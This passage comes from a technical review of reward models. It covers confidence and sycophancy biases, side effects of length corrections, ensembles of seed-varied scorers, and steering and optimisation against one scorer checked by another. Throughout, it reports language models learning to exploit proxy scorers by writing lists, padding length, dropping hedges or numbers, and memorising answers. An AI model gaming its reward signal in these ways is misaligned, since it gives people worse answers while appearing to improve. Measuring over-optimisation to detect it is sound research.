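Fein and colleagues ran a much larger test of confidence, using about 27,000 test questions from four question sets. They compared "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". When the correct answer was hedged, its win rate against an unhedged wrong answer fell by an average of 23 percentage points, with drops of 9 to 31 points depending on the reward model. The Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model did worst on a set of maths questions, where it scored the hedged correct answer higher only 26.5% of the time.

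All five models also tended to prefer a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one, except the Allen Institute model on one question set. This is the opposite of what *reward-lens* found for the earlier Skywork model. It is based on far more data, although the newer models were trained on a different dataset.

If a revision deleted "I'm not entirely sure" from a wrong answer, most or all of these models would raise its score. Because the models share this error, adding a second scorer gives little protection against it.

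Some of the models' scores depend partly on whether confidence is justified. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and noted which label earned the highest score. Across the five models, the correlation between the preferred label and the answer's correctness ranged from zero to 0.35.

For sycophancy, they kept only the questions that a reward model had answered correctly, in the sense that the correct option received the highest score. They then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message, such as "I think the answer is 12". The models switched to the user's answer at these rates:

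| Reward model | Switched to the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 24% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 63% |

Some of these switches may be instability, because a scorer that only just got a question right could change its ranking after any change to the prompt. But all five scorers shift in the same direction, which conflicts with the strong penalties for sycophancy in *reward-lens*. Those penalties came from only two pairs per model, so Fein and colleagues' result deserves more weight, at least for agreement with a factual mistake. The rates vary between scorers, so a second scorer would catch some of these errors.

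### Correcting one preference can strengthen another

One published method corrects a reward model's preference for length by fitting a smooth curve of score against length over many answers, then subtracting the curve from the scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested it on five reward models with prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. It worked very well by the usual check, which pools answers to all prompts. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

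The result was different among answers to the same prompt, which are what best-of-n compares. There, the corrected scores of all four newer models favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation with length was larger in magnitude than before the correction. On maths problems, the corrected scores of all five models favoured longer answers, and the four newer models did so more strongly than before. In one case, the accuracy of the chosen maths answers fell by 3.6 percentage points.

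An invented example shows how the pooled check can mislead. A recipe question has answers of 100 and 120 words that both score 1, and an essay question has answers of 500 and 520 words that both score 5. Within each question, the score doesn't change with length, but across all four answers it rises by about 0.01 per word. Subtracting that trend takes 0.2 more from the longer answer to each question, so the shorter one now scores higher. The score gap between the questions may come entirely from the arbitrary constant C(x).

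Fein and colleagues' own correction for length edits the reward model's internal state. They average that state over verbose solutions, subtract the average over concise ones, and remove the part of each answer's state that lies along the difference. With 64 candidate answers per prompt, this reduced the average within-prompt correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04 in absolute value on AlpacaEval, and from 0.076 to 0.007 on maths problems. A similar correction for sycophancy failed because it made the models less likely to agree with users, whether the users were right or wrong.

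Even a correction that does reduce length can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a Skywork-Reward-V2 scorer and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had neither side effect. A likely explanation is that hedges add length and the scorer already penalised them, so dropping them was an easy way to raise the score.

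They call this bias substitution, and prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule it out. In their simplest case, the score is the sum of three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. If λ is the weight of the KL penalty in training, removing length changes the average quality of the trained model's answers by

−ρ / λ,

where ρ is the correlation between length and quality in the starting model's answers. The correction lowers quality if that model's longer answers tend to be better, and raises it if they tend to be worse. The same formula applies to confidence, so if the longer answers are the less confident ones, removing length makes the trained model more confident. The fixed test set contains other answers, so its results are identical in every case.

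Features are correlated in real answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A scorer that favours short answers could therefore favour flattery without any direct preference for it. The researchers also surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough to rule out this kind of side effect. They recommend using the corrected scorer to select answers or train a model, then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers.

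## Experiments with reward models that differ only in random seed

Open reward models usually differ in base model, preference data and training method, so when a gain under one shrinks under another, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues removed nearly all of these differences by training the same reward model many times on the same preference data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

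### Twenty-five models from one recipe

The random seed affects a reward model at two stages. In pretraining, where a language model learns from ordinary text, the seed determines the network's starting weights and which texts it is trained on. In fine-tuning, where the model learns from preferences, the seed typically determines the order of the training pairs and the starting weights of the new scoring layer. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times to produce 25 reward models. They did this at three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and for three tasks.

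The first task, TL;DR, is to summarise Reddit posts. The second, Helpfulness, is to write an assistant's next reply in a conversation. The reward models for these two tasks learned from human preferences. The third task, XSum/NLI, is to summarise news articles without adding anything the article doesn't support. Its reward models learned from labels on single examples.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models for TL;DR averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so accuracy was little help in choosing between them. Their training included the penalty that centres each pair's scores near zero, so score levels are comparable between models.

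T5 models are small and old by current standards, so the exact figures may not apply to today's reward models. But the experimental design separates the two sources of randomness more cleanly than any comparison of published reward models could.

### How much of the gain carries over

In the TL;DR experiment, the guide scorer chose the best of n summaries of each post, and the other reward models of the same size then scored that choice. These are the average scores for the 3-billion-parameter models, with the transfer ratios they imply:

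| n | Guide scorer | Same pretraining | Different pretraining | Ratio, same | Ratio, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 | | |
| 2 | 1.309 | 1.245 | 1.159 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 2.449 | 2.256 | 2.023 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

At n = 64, the gain is 2.881 − 0.673 = 2.208 when measured by the guide scorer, 1.958 by models that share its pretraining, and 1.676 by models that don't. About 11% of the guide's gain therefore depends on its own fine-tuning seed, and another 13% depends on its pretraining seed. The remaining 76% appears under all the models, but it isn't all real improvement, because it includes any errors that the 25 models share, and they probably share quite a few. The larger T5-XXL model, trained on the same preferences, predicted 79.5% of the held-out choices correctly, so some of the smaller models' mistakes were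 avoidable.

The transfer ratio hardly changes between n = 2 and n = 64, as the three-part model predicts when errors are normal. Under that model, the ratio also equals the correlation between two scorers on unselected answers. A correlation of 0.76 would mean that two scorers agree on the better of two random summaries 77% of the time, and a correlation of 0.89 would mean they agree 85% of the time. Reward models with different pretraining actually agreed 78% of the time, and those with the same pretraining agreed 86% of the time. The three-part model therefore fits well, at least for best-of-n with up to 64 summaries.

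Two reward models can rank different answers first and still give each other's top answer a high score. With 64 candidate summaries, reward models with different pretraining ranked the same summary first only 26% of the time, and those with the same pretraining did so 43% of the time. Most of the gain measured by one model still appeared in the other's scores, presumably because several of the 64 summaries were good.

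Larger reward models were more accurate, but their gains didn't carry over any better:

| Parameters | Held-out accuracy | Guide's gain at n = 64 | Ratio, same pretraining | Ratio, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% | 1.39 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 770 million | 69.3% | 2.12 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% | 2.21 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

On Helpfulness, where n went up to 32, the ratios for reward models with different pretraining seeds were 0.78, 0.79 and 0.81 from the smallest model size to the largest, a slight improvement for a nearly fourteenfold increase in size. The ratios for models with the same pretraining seed fell with size on both tasks, so the fine-tuning seed mattered more in the larger models.

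An outside scorer trained on different preference data would probably have a lower transfer ratio, if it were otherwise similar.

### Agreement falls during training

Eisenstein and colleagues also tested whether the reward models still agreed as reinforcement learning changed a language model's answers. During training on TL;DR, they sampled five summaries of each post every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked the summaries. The average Spearman correlation fell, especially when the KL penalty was weak. It was also substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining.

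Two reward models that agree on ordinary answers may therefore agree less on the answers that training produces. Some of this drop in agreement may instead occur because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied, and similar summaries are harder to rank consistently than different ones.

Anthropic ran a related test a year earlier in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The researchers split their preference data in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They trained language models against the reward models from the first half and checked the results with those from the second. They tested seven sizes of language model and seven sizes of second-half reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

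In every case, the reward model guiding training and the outside reward model gave similar scores early in training, but later the outside model's scores were lower. Larger guiding models were less prone to this divergence. Eisenstein and colleagues found no clear benefit of size, but they tested a much narrower range of sizes and used best-of-n to measure the effect.

The Anthropic researchers called their test inconclusive because reward models trained on the two halves of the preference data might have the same weaknesses. Eisenstein and colleagues add a reason to expect this, which is that the base models had all learned from the same pretraining data. Separate preference data removes one source of shared error but not the errors that come from pretraining, so the gap between the two scores may understate the problem.

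A likely cause of the divergence is that the reward models were trained on few very good answers. Anthropic's later reward model, trained on a wider range of data, was less accurate when comparing better answers. Its accuracy was 74% on pairs from Anthropic's earlier models but only 67% on pairs from models that had already been through reinforcement learning.

### Combining several reward models

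If reward models make different mistakes, combining them should help. A group of models whose scores are combined is called an ensemble, and the result depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose five reward models all give answer P a score of 2, while four of them give answer Q a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 8. Eisenstein and colleagues tested these four rules:

| Rule | Answer P | Answer Q | Chosen answer |
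|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2.4 | Q |
| Median | 2 | 1 | P |
| Minimum | 2 | 1 | P |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 2 | −0.4 | P |

The mean is the only rule that lets one enthusiastic scorer decide the outcome. The others protect against a single bad score.

In practice, the choice of rule made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five models with either different pretraining seeds or only different fine-tuning seeds, and had each ensemble choose the best of n answers. T5-XXL then compared the chosen answers with ordinary ones from the same language model. For the 3-billion-parameter models, using the mean, the win rates were:

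| Guide | TL;DR, n = 64 | Helpfulness, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

On TL;DR, the four rules gave win rates between 88.3% and 90.0% for the ensemble with different pretraining, with the mean highest. For the 220-million-parameter models, the minimum and the mean minus standard deviation did slightly better than the other rules. Smaller models may produce more outlying scores like the 8 in the example, which would make these more cautious rules more useful.

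Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed, which fits the transfer ratios. It also takes much more compute, since each ensemble member needs its own pretraining run. A larger reward model is an alternative. On TL;DR, an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining seeds reached a win rate of 85.0%, almost the same as a single 3-billion-parameter model.

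Ensembles made a larger difference in reinforcement learning. These are the average T5-XXL scores on Helpfulness after training against 220-million-parameter reward models, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty:

| λ | One reward model | Five with the same pretraining | Five with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

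With a strong penalty, the three reward signals gave similar results. As the penalty weakened, the language model trained against a single reward model declined first and furthest. The one trained against the ensemble with different pretraining kept improving for longer, but its score also fell when the penalty weight λ dropped from 0.05 to 0.025. At the two larger sizes, models trained against such ensembles showed no such decline when scored by T5-XXL.

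T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the reward models that guided the answers, so it might miss some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on that data, to compare answers guided by the 3-billion-parameter reward models. PaLM 2 also preferred the answers chosen by ensembles. But its comparisons showed more over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as the language model moved further from its starting point. Even a larger, more accurate outside scorer can therefore miss some over-optimisation if it shares training data with the guiding reward model.

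The difference between the two kinds of ensemble was also less clear in PaLM 2's evaluations. In best-of-n, ensembles with different pretraining were significantly better on TL;DR, but the difference on Helpfulness was not significant.

### Errors that every member made

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the trained models' answers that the ensembles had failed to prevent. They found five such changes using 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining.

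On Helpfulness, the trained models began to write lists. About half of their answers were lists when they were guided by the ensemble, or by any one of three of its five members. Only about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists, and the share was roughly the same among preferred and rejected answers, so people's choices gave no obvious reason to favour lists.

On TL;DR, average summary length doubled. The longest passage that a summary shared with the original post also roughly doubled, so the summaries contained more copied text. Here, training amplified slight preferences that did exist in the data, where people had chosen somewhat longer summaries and slightly more copying.

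With the XSum/NLI factuality models, by contrast, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Leaving out numbers is an easy way to get a high factuality score, since a summary without figures can't get one wrong. Ensembles gave only small improvements on this task, and whether their members shared pretraining made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model led the language model to the same simple strategy.

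Averaging can't correct these shared errors, and penalising disagreement doesn't help because there is little of it. Ensembles tend to show uncertainty about answers near the boundary between good and bad, but they often underestimate it for answers far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can lead a language model to produce such answers, and all the reward models then extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

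If someone rewrote a set of answers as lists, all five reward models might score them higher, and sign agreement would be high. No one rated the final answers, so the experiment doesn't establish how much people would dislike the lists. But the preferences recorded in the data can't easily explain a sixfold increase in lists.

### More favourable results with synthetic labels

Earlier in 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. This 7-billion-parameter model labelled answer pairs for much smaller reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In some experiments they also flipped a random 25% of the labels, because human judges often disagree at about that rate.

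Their ensembles usually had five members, which shared the same pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning seed. Besides the mean and the minimum, they tested a rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance:

combined score = mean − w × variance.

With w = 0.5, answer Q in the example above would get 2.4 − 0.5 × 7.84 = −1.52.

Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, far more than the 64 that Eisenstein and colleagues used. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. These percentages depend on where the gold score's zero lies, so whether the curves rise or fall is more informative. The gold score never fell with the minimum or the variance rule, and it fell with the mean only when the labels were noisy.

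In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

The variance between ensemble members may explain why caution helped. With noisy labels, this variance grew by a factor of about 2.5 when training maximized the mean score, but only by about 20% under the variance rule. Maximizing the mean had apparently led to answers that some members overrated and others didn't.

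These results were more favourable even though all the members shared their pretraining, which should have made the ensembles less effective. A likely explanation is that the gold model was used both to supply the labels and to score the results. If it scored lists too highly, lists would count as better answers in this experiment, and reward models that learned to favour them would be correct. The design can therefore reveal errors in learning the gold model's preferences, but not errors in the preferences themselves. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, which reward models trained on the same data can get wrong in the same ways.

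Randomly flipping labels also gives ensembles an advantage they may not have with human judges, who may well have consistent biases. Random flips don't consistently favour any style of answer, so the small reward models probably made many errors that differed between seeds, and combining scores removes such errors.

The two groups also measured reinforcement learning differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the score and the KL divergence during a run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate model for each value of λ until its score roughly levelled off. An unfinished run may not yet have fully exploited the reward model, so measuring during a run could make over-optimisation look milder at a given divergence.

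### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as long to score an answer, so researchers have looked for versions that need less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three separate scoring layers. Most of the computation happens once, and each layer then produces its own score. The language model and the reward model had 1.3 billion parameters each, and a gold model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the results. With a single ordinary reward model, the gold score rose and then fell, and the three-layer version reduced that fall. However, the three scores depend on the same internal features, so an error in those features would affect all three scores.

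Another approach is to merge several networks into one by averaging their weights. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copied parts of a language model eight times to create "experts" within a single network. They trained this network on preferences, with one expert always active and a varying number of the other seven active for each token, then merged all eight into an ordinary reward model. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, the merged model scored answers as fast as a single reward model, while an ensemble of four took about four times as long.

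Merging reward models reduced over-optimisation but didn't end it. During reinforcement learning, the gold score still peaked and then fell, though it stayed well above the score from training against an ordinary reward model. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models that guided the reinforcement learning, an overlap that had made T5-XXL too lenient.

Fu and Xue also had GPT-4.1 nano, which they hadn't trained on that data for this comparison, judge the final answers. Against an ordinary ensemble using the mean, the version trained with four of the seven experts active won 11.8% of comparisons and lost 17.1%. The version with six active won 22.0% and lost 17.6%. Most comparisons were ties, so the main advantage of merging seems to be speed.

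### Disagreement as a warning

Ensembles can also help identify which scores to distrust. For *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models from Google's Gemma 2B with the same data and settings. The models gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. That result alone is weak evidence of real disagreement, because each model may add a different arbitrary constant to all its scores for that prompt.

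The same researchers use the variance between scores to adjust the KL penalty, so that a language model is slower to favour answers on which the reward models disagree. In a simulated choice between three options, ordinary optimisation did worse than choosing at random 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% with the adjusted penalty. They also trained GPT-2 80 times with each method, using the ten-model ensemble to guide training and the open reward model FsfairX to judge quality. Results varied less between runs with the adjusted penalty.

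Their theory assumes that each answer's error is independent and averages zero, and the penalty does little about errors that all ten models share. For benefit scores, the variance of the difference between two answers' scores would make more sense, because the constants cancel.

In the three-part model, scores alone can't separate shared error from true quality. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that this holds even without assuming normally distributed errors. Adding any feature of an answer to true quality and subtracting the same amount from every scorer's error leaves the scores and the disagreements between them unchanged.

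A noisy outside measure of quality can make scorers' errors look more correlated than they are. If an analyst estimates each scorer's error by subtracting a stronger judge's score, any mistake by that judge appears in every estimate. Afrin and Shihab found that four scorers from several model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.56. However, they measured errors against another reward model, so some of that correlation may come from that model's own errors.

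They also compared ways of combining five scorers on school maths problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the five scorers together chose one. On 120 test problems, averaging the scores led to a correct choice 10.0% of the time. Five other methods were correct 7.5% to 10.8% of the time, and none was clearly better or worse than averaging. Using all five scorers instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8.

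The ensemble improved the accuracy of the scores more than the quality of the choices. Selection inflated its scores much less than it inflated the scores of single reward models. But the language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so most choices were between wrong solutions. The rules for combining scores could differ more in their results with a stronger language model.

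## Answers improved against one reward model and scored by others

In the matched-seed experiments, about three-quarters of the gain from choosing the best of 64 summaries carried over to reward models with different pretraining. Published reward models differ in much more than their seeds, so less of the gain may carry over between them. Many methods also optimize harder against the guide scorer than best-of-64 does. A revision loop may use 15 of its scores per answer, and a training run may use tens of thousands of its scores while the language model changes in response.

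### Revision without a guide scorer

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model answer prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticise its answer in light of a written principle and rewrite it, up to four times. They scored each version with preference models (their name for reward models) trained on people's comparisons of answers. The harmlessness score rose with each revision, as did the score from a model trained on both harmlessness and helpfulness, but the score from a model trained only on helpfulness fell.

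None of these scores influenced the revisions, so the gains contain no selection effect. The opposite signs needn't be errors, because a refusal can be less harmful and less helpful than the answer it replaces. A general-purpose reward model combines harmlessness and helpfulness using weights that its user usually doesn't know, and two such models could disagree about a refusal only because their weights differ.

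### Revision with a reward model in the loop

*Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to guide revision. A language model writes five answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. The language model then compares the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and writes an explanation of why the first is better. It turns that explanation into suggestions for improvement and follows them to write five new answers. The next round starts from the highest- and lowest-scoring of all the answers so far. After two rounds there are 15 answers, and the method returns the one with the highest score.

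One published example starts with the question "How do you get water in the desert?" The explanation listed comprehensiveness as a strength of the better answer, and the suggestions were to add real-life examples, limitations and further tips. The answer grew from about 250 words to about 420. It gained a sentence on Bedouin wells and one on fog harvesting in Chile, but also advice to use water-efficient appliances. A reward model that favours detail could reward all these additions.

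Li and colleagues compare this with a revision-only baseline, in which the language model criticises and rewrites the best answer so far without seeing a worse one. The baseline still gets some guidance from the reward model, which picks the answer to revise. Both methods raised the average score of the new answers, and the full method scored higher from the second round onward. The largest gain came in the first round. For language models that had already trained on preferences, revision alone added little. With a smaller language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the full method's scores fell from round to round. The researchers attribute this to the model's difficulty in following the critiques.

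All those curves show the guide's own scores. The researchers did use two guides, FsfairX and a reward model from the Tulu 3 project, to revise answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that hadn't trained on preferences. FsfairX then scored both sets of answers on 500 prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations:

| Answers | Average FsfairX score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −4.1 | |
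| After training on FsfairX's choices | −2.8 | 1.3 |
| Two rounds of revision guided by FsfairX | −0.6 | 3.5 |
| Two rounds of revision guided by Tulu | 0.1 | 4.2 |

The gain under FsfairX was larger when Tulu was the guide than when FsfairX was. This couldn't happen if both guides had chosen from the same 15 answers, because FsfairX's choice would have the highest FsfairX score. The difference must therefore come from the rewriting or from chance. Perhaps Tulu picked pairs of answers that led to more useful critiques. On BeaverTails, a set of safety prompts, the Tulu-guided answers again scored higher under FsfairX (−4.1 versus −4.8).

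This is good evidence that the gain isn't specific to Tulu. Li and colleagues don't report the reverse test, which would be Tulu's scores for the answers that FsfairX guided. Both reward models also belong to the Llama 3 family, so they may both give higher scores to long, thorough answers, and this comparison wouldn't reveal that.

### Steering the choice of each token

A reward model can also intervene while the language model is writing. In ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, the language model proposes its most likely next tokens, typically ten. The reward model scores the text so far with each of them added, and the method picks the token with the highest value of

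log-probability + (1/β) × score.

An answer of 128 tokens therefore takes 1,280 scores. The factor 1/β sets how hard the method pushes on the guide scorer.

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) raised this factor in steps from 0.5 to 2, with Qwen3-8B writing the answers. The guide's average score rose, but at the higher settings GPT-4 rated the steered answer equal to or better than an ordinary one in fewer than 40% of comparisons. Capping the score for each token at 2 prevented the problem but lowered the guide's score.

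Their own method replaces the raw score r with

B × σ(α(r − m)),

where B is the maximum, α sets the steepness and m is a threshold that depends on the prompt. Text that scores well above m gets nearly B, and text well below it gets nearly zero. They derive this form from a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. Here the first player chooses the reward and the language model responds to it.

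An example from the same work shows why distorting the reward can help. Suppose a language model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values them at 1 and 2. With 1/β = 1 and ideal steering, the neutral answer's share rises to 23%. If the reward model assigns 0 and 3 instead, the share rises to 69%, because the exaggerated preference outweighs the language model's tendency to give the slanted answer. The same distortion would exaggerate a mistaken preference just as much, so checking with another reward model is particularly useful here.

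Wang and colleagues ran that check on three combinations of scorers. Skywork-Llama is the first 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model, Skywork-Qwen is the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, and UltraRM-13B is an older open reward model. Controlled decoding steers with a small network that predicts the final score from unfinished text. The last four columns give the outside scorer's average for each way of treating the guide's scores:

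| Guide scorer | Outside scorer | Steering | Raw | Rescaled by minimum and maximum | Rescaled by mean and standard deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | ARGS | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.09 | 3.40 |
| UltraRM-13B | Skywork-Llama | Controlled decoding | −0.97 | −1.07 | −0.86 | −0.66 |
| Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM-13B | ARGS | −4.58 | −4.60 | −4.60 | −4.52 |

The threshold method had the highest raw score in every row, with leads of 0.20, 0.31 and 0.06. But the outside scorers never scored the ordinary, unsteered answers, so the benefit score and transfer ratio can't be calculated. The table can therefore only be used to rank the steering methods against each other, not to tell whether they improved the answers. In the last row, for example, every method made the answers worse if the unsteered ones would have scored −4.3 under UltraRM, but improved them if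 the unsteered score would have been −5.0.

Even in that ranking, the gaps between methods are different under the guide. In the main experiment corresponding to the first row, the guide scored the raw method at 1.87, the threshold method at 2.04 and the method using the mean and standard deviation at 0.37. Assuming the settings were the same, the threshold method's lead over the raw method went from 0.17 under the guide to 0.20 under the outside scorer, while the mean and standard deviation method's deficit shrank from 1.50 to 0.11. No single conversion factor between the two scorers could produce both changes.

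### UltraRM and the two Skywork models

Wang and colleagues suspected that the lead was only 0.06 because UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen rank answers differently. To measure the difference, they had Qwen3 write ten answers to each of 300 prompts and ranked each set of ten with all three reward models.

| Pair of scorers | Answer pairs ranked in opposite orders | Prompts with the same top answer |
|---|---|---|
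| UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen | 40.3% | 19.7% |
| UltraRM and Skywork-Llama | 31.0% | 35.7% |

UltraRM disagreed with Skywork-Qwen about 9 percentage points more often than with Skywork-Llama. Two scorers ranking at random would disagree on 50% of pairs and share a top answer on 10% of prompts, so the rankings from UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen were close to unrelated. If the scores are roughly normal, the disagreement rates imply that UltraRM's correlation is about 0.30 with Skywork-Qwen and 0.56 with Skywork-Llama. The three-part model would then predict transfer ratios of about the same size for best-of-n, well below the 0.76 for matched reward models with different pretraining. Part of the difference may come from how similar the ten replies to each prompt were.

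The pair with more disagreement showed the smaller lead, as the researchers expected. This only weakly supports their explanation, because the two rows also differ in steering method, guide model and the outside scorer's units.

The lead of 0.06 may also be due to chance. In another test, Wang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the guide's scores during steering and then scored the answers without the noise. The raw method's average fell from 3.23 to 3.14 on one dataset but rose from 3.26 to 3.31 on the other. Noise shouldn't improve the steering, so differences of about 0.05 probably mean little, at least on Skywork-Qwen's scale. The threshold method's averages barely changed, which suggests it tolerates random error. But another reward model's errors are more likely to be consistent biases than fresh noise at each token.

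### Prompts optimised under different scorers

Optimisation can also change a language model's instructions. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) improved the two system prompts of an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. A second language model read records of the agent's work, along with feedback on its citations, and proposed new prompts. The optimiser kept the prompts that did well on 24 validation tasks. Language-model judges, rather than reward models, scored the answers. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right one scored up to 1 depending on whether its links worked and its sources supported its claims.

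In the first run, the best prompt gained 0.202 on the validation tasks but only 0.079 on 500 tasks about new topics. The same judges scored both sets, so the drop doesn't come from a change of scorer. The optimiser had picked the best of seven prompts using 24 noisy scores, which inflates the winner's score in the same way as best-of-n. Nearly half of the winning prompt was memorised answers to training questions. The gain on those questions was only 0.090, so the memorised answers were useless.

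The researchers then ran the optimiser under four versions of the scoring and rescored every resulting prompt with one fixed scorer on 120 tasks about new topics. These are averages over two runs each:

| Scoring during optimisation | Gain under its own scoring, validation tasks | Gain under the fixed scorer, new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine scale, feedback on each aspect | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Three-level scale, feedback on each aspect | 0.150 | 0.079 |
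| Fine scale, three scorings averaged | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| Fine scale, one overall number | 0.040 | −0.021 |

All four gains shrank, by 0.043, 0.071, 0.050 and 0.061. The first row already used the fixed scorer, so only its tasks changed, and its loss of 0.043 can't come from a change of scorer. The other rows lost at most 0.028 more, which could easily be noise, since the two runs of the three-level version differed by 0.079. These results therefore show little sign of a scorer-specific gain, though an analyst who changed the scorer and the tasks together might have taken the whole loss as evidence of one.

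The fixed scorer wasn't a fully independent judge either. Lumer and colleagues did rescore 12 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, which comes from a different developer than the judges used in optimisation. The gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 under the original judges. This is encouraging, but 12 tasks are too few to establish which gain is larger.

In the last row of the table, the optimiser received only one overall number as feedback, so it couldn't learn that, for example, a source was on the right topic but didn't support the claim. The prompts it found scored slightly higher on validation but lower on new topics. More informative feedback may therefore help gains carry over to new topics, though two runs per version are too few to be sure.

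### Proxy and gold scores during training

Training pushes harder still on the guide scorer. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the gold model that stood in for people had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies, their name for the guide scorers, had between 3 million and 3 billion. During reinforcement learning, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score followed a curve of the form

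d(α − β log d),

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. This curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but left the relation between gold score and distance unchanged, so it worked much like stopping early.

Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so the same KL divergence can correspond to very different amounts of exploitation under the two methods.

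Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a newer version of this experiment with short stories. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This model was the gold judge, and they used its labels on other pairs to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They then used each small judge to train a language model with online direct preference optimisation. The language model wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and an update made the chosen story more likely. Each run used up to about 90,000 prompts.

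Some judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first. The clearest divergence occurred when a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge guided a language model of the same size:

| Training step | Guide's rating | Gold rating |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 1808 | 803 |
| 460 | 1972 | 502 |

These are Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of being preferred. Over those 140 steps, the guide's rating rose by 163 points, which implies that it preferred the later stories to the earlier ones about 72% of the time. The gold rating fell by 301 points, so the gold judge would have preferred the later stories only about 15% of the time. The ratings 1808 and 803 can't be meaningfully compared, because each judge's ratings come from a separate calculation with its own zero.

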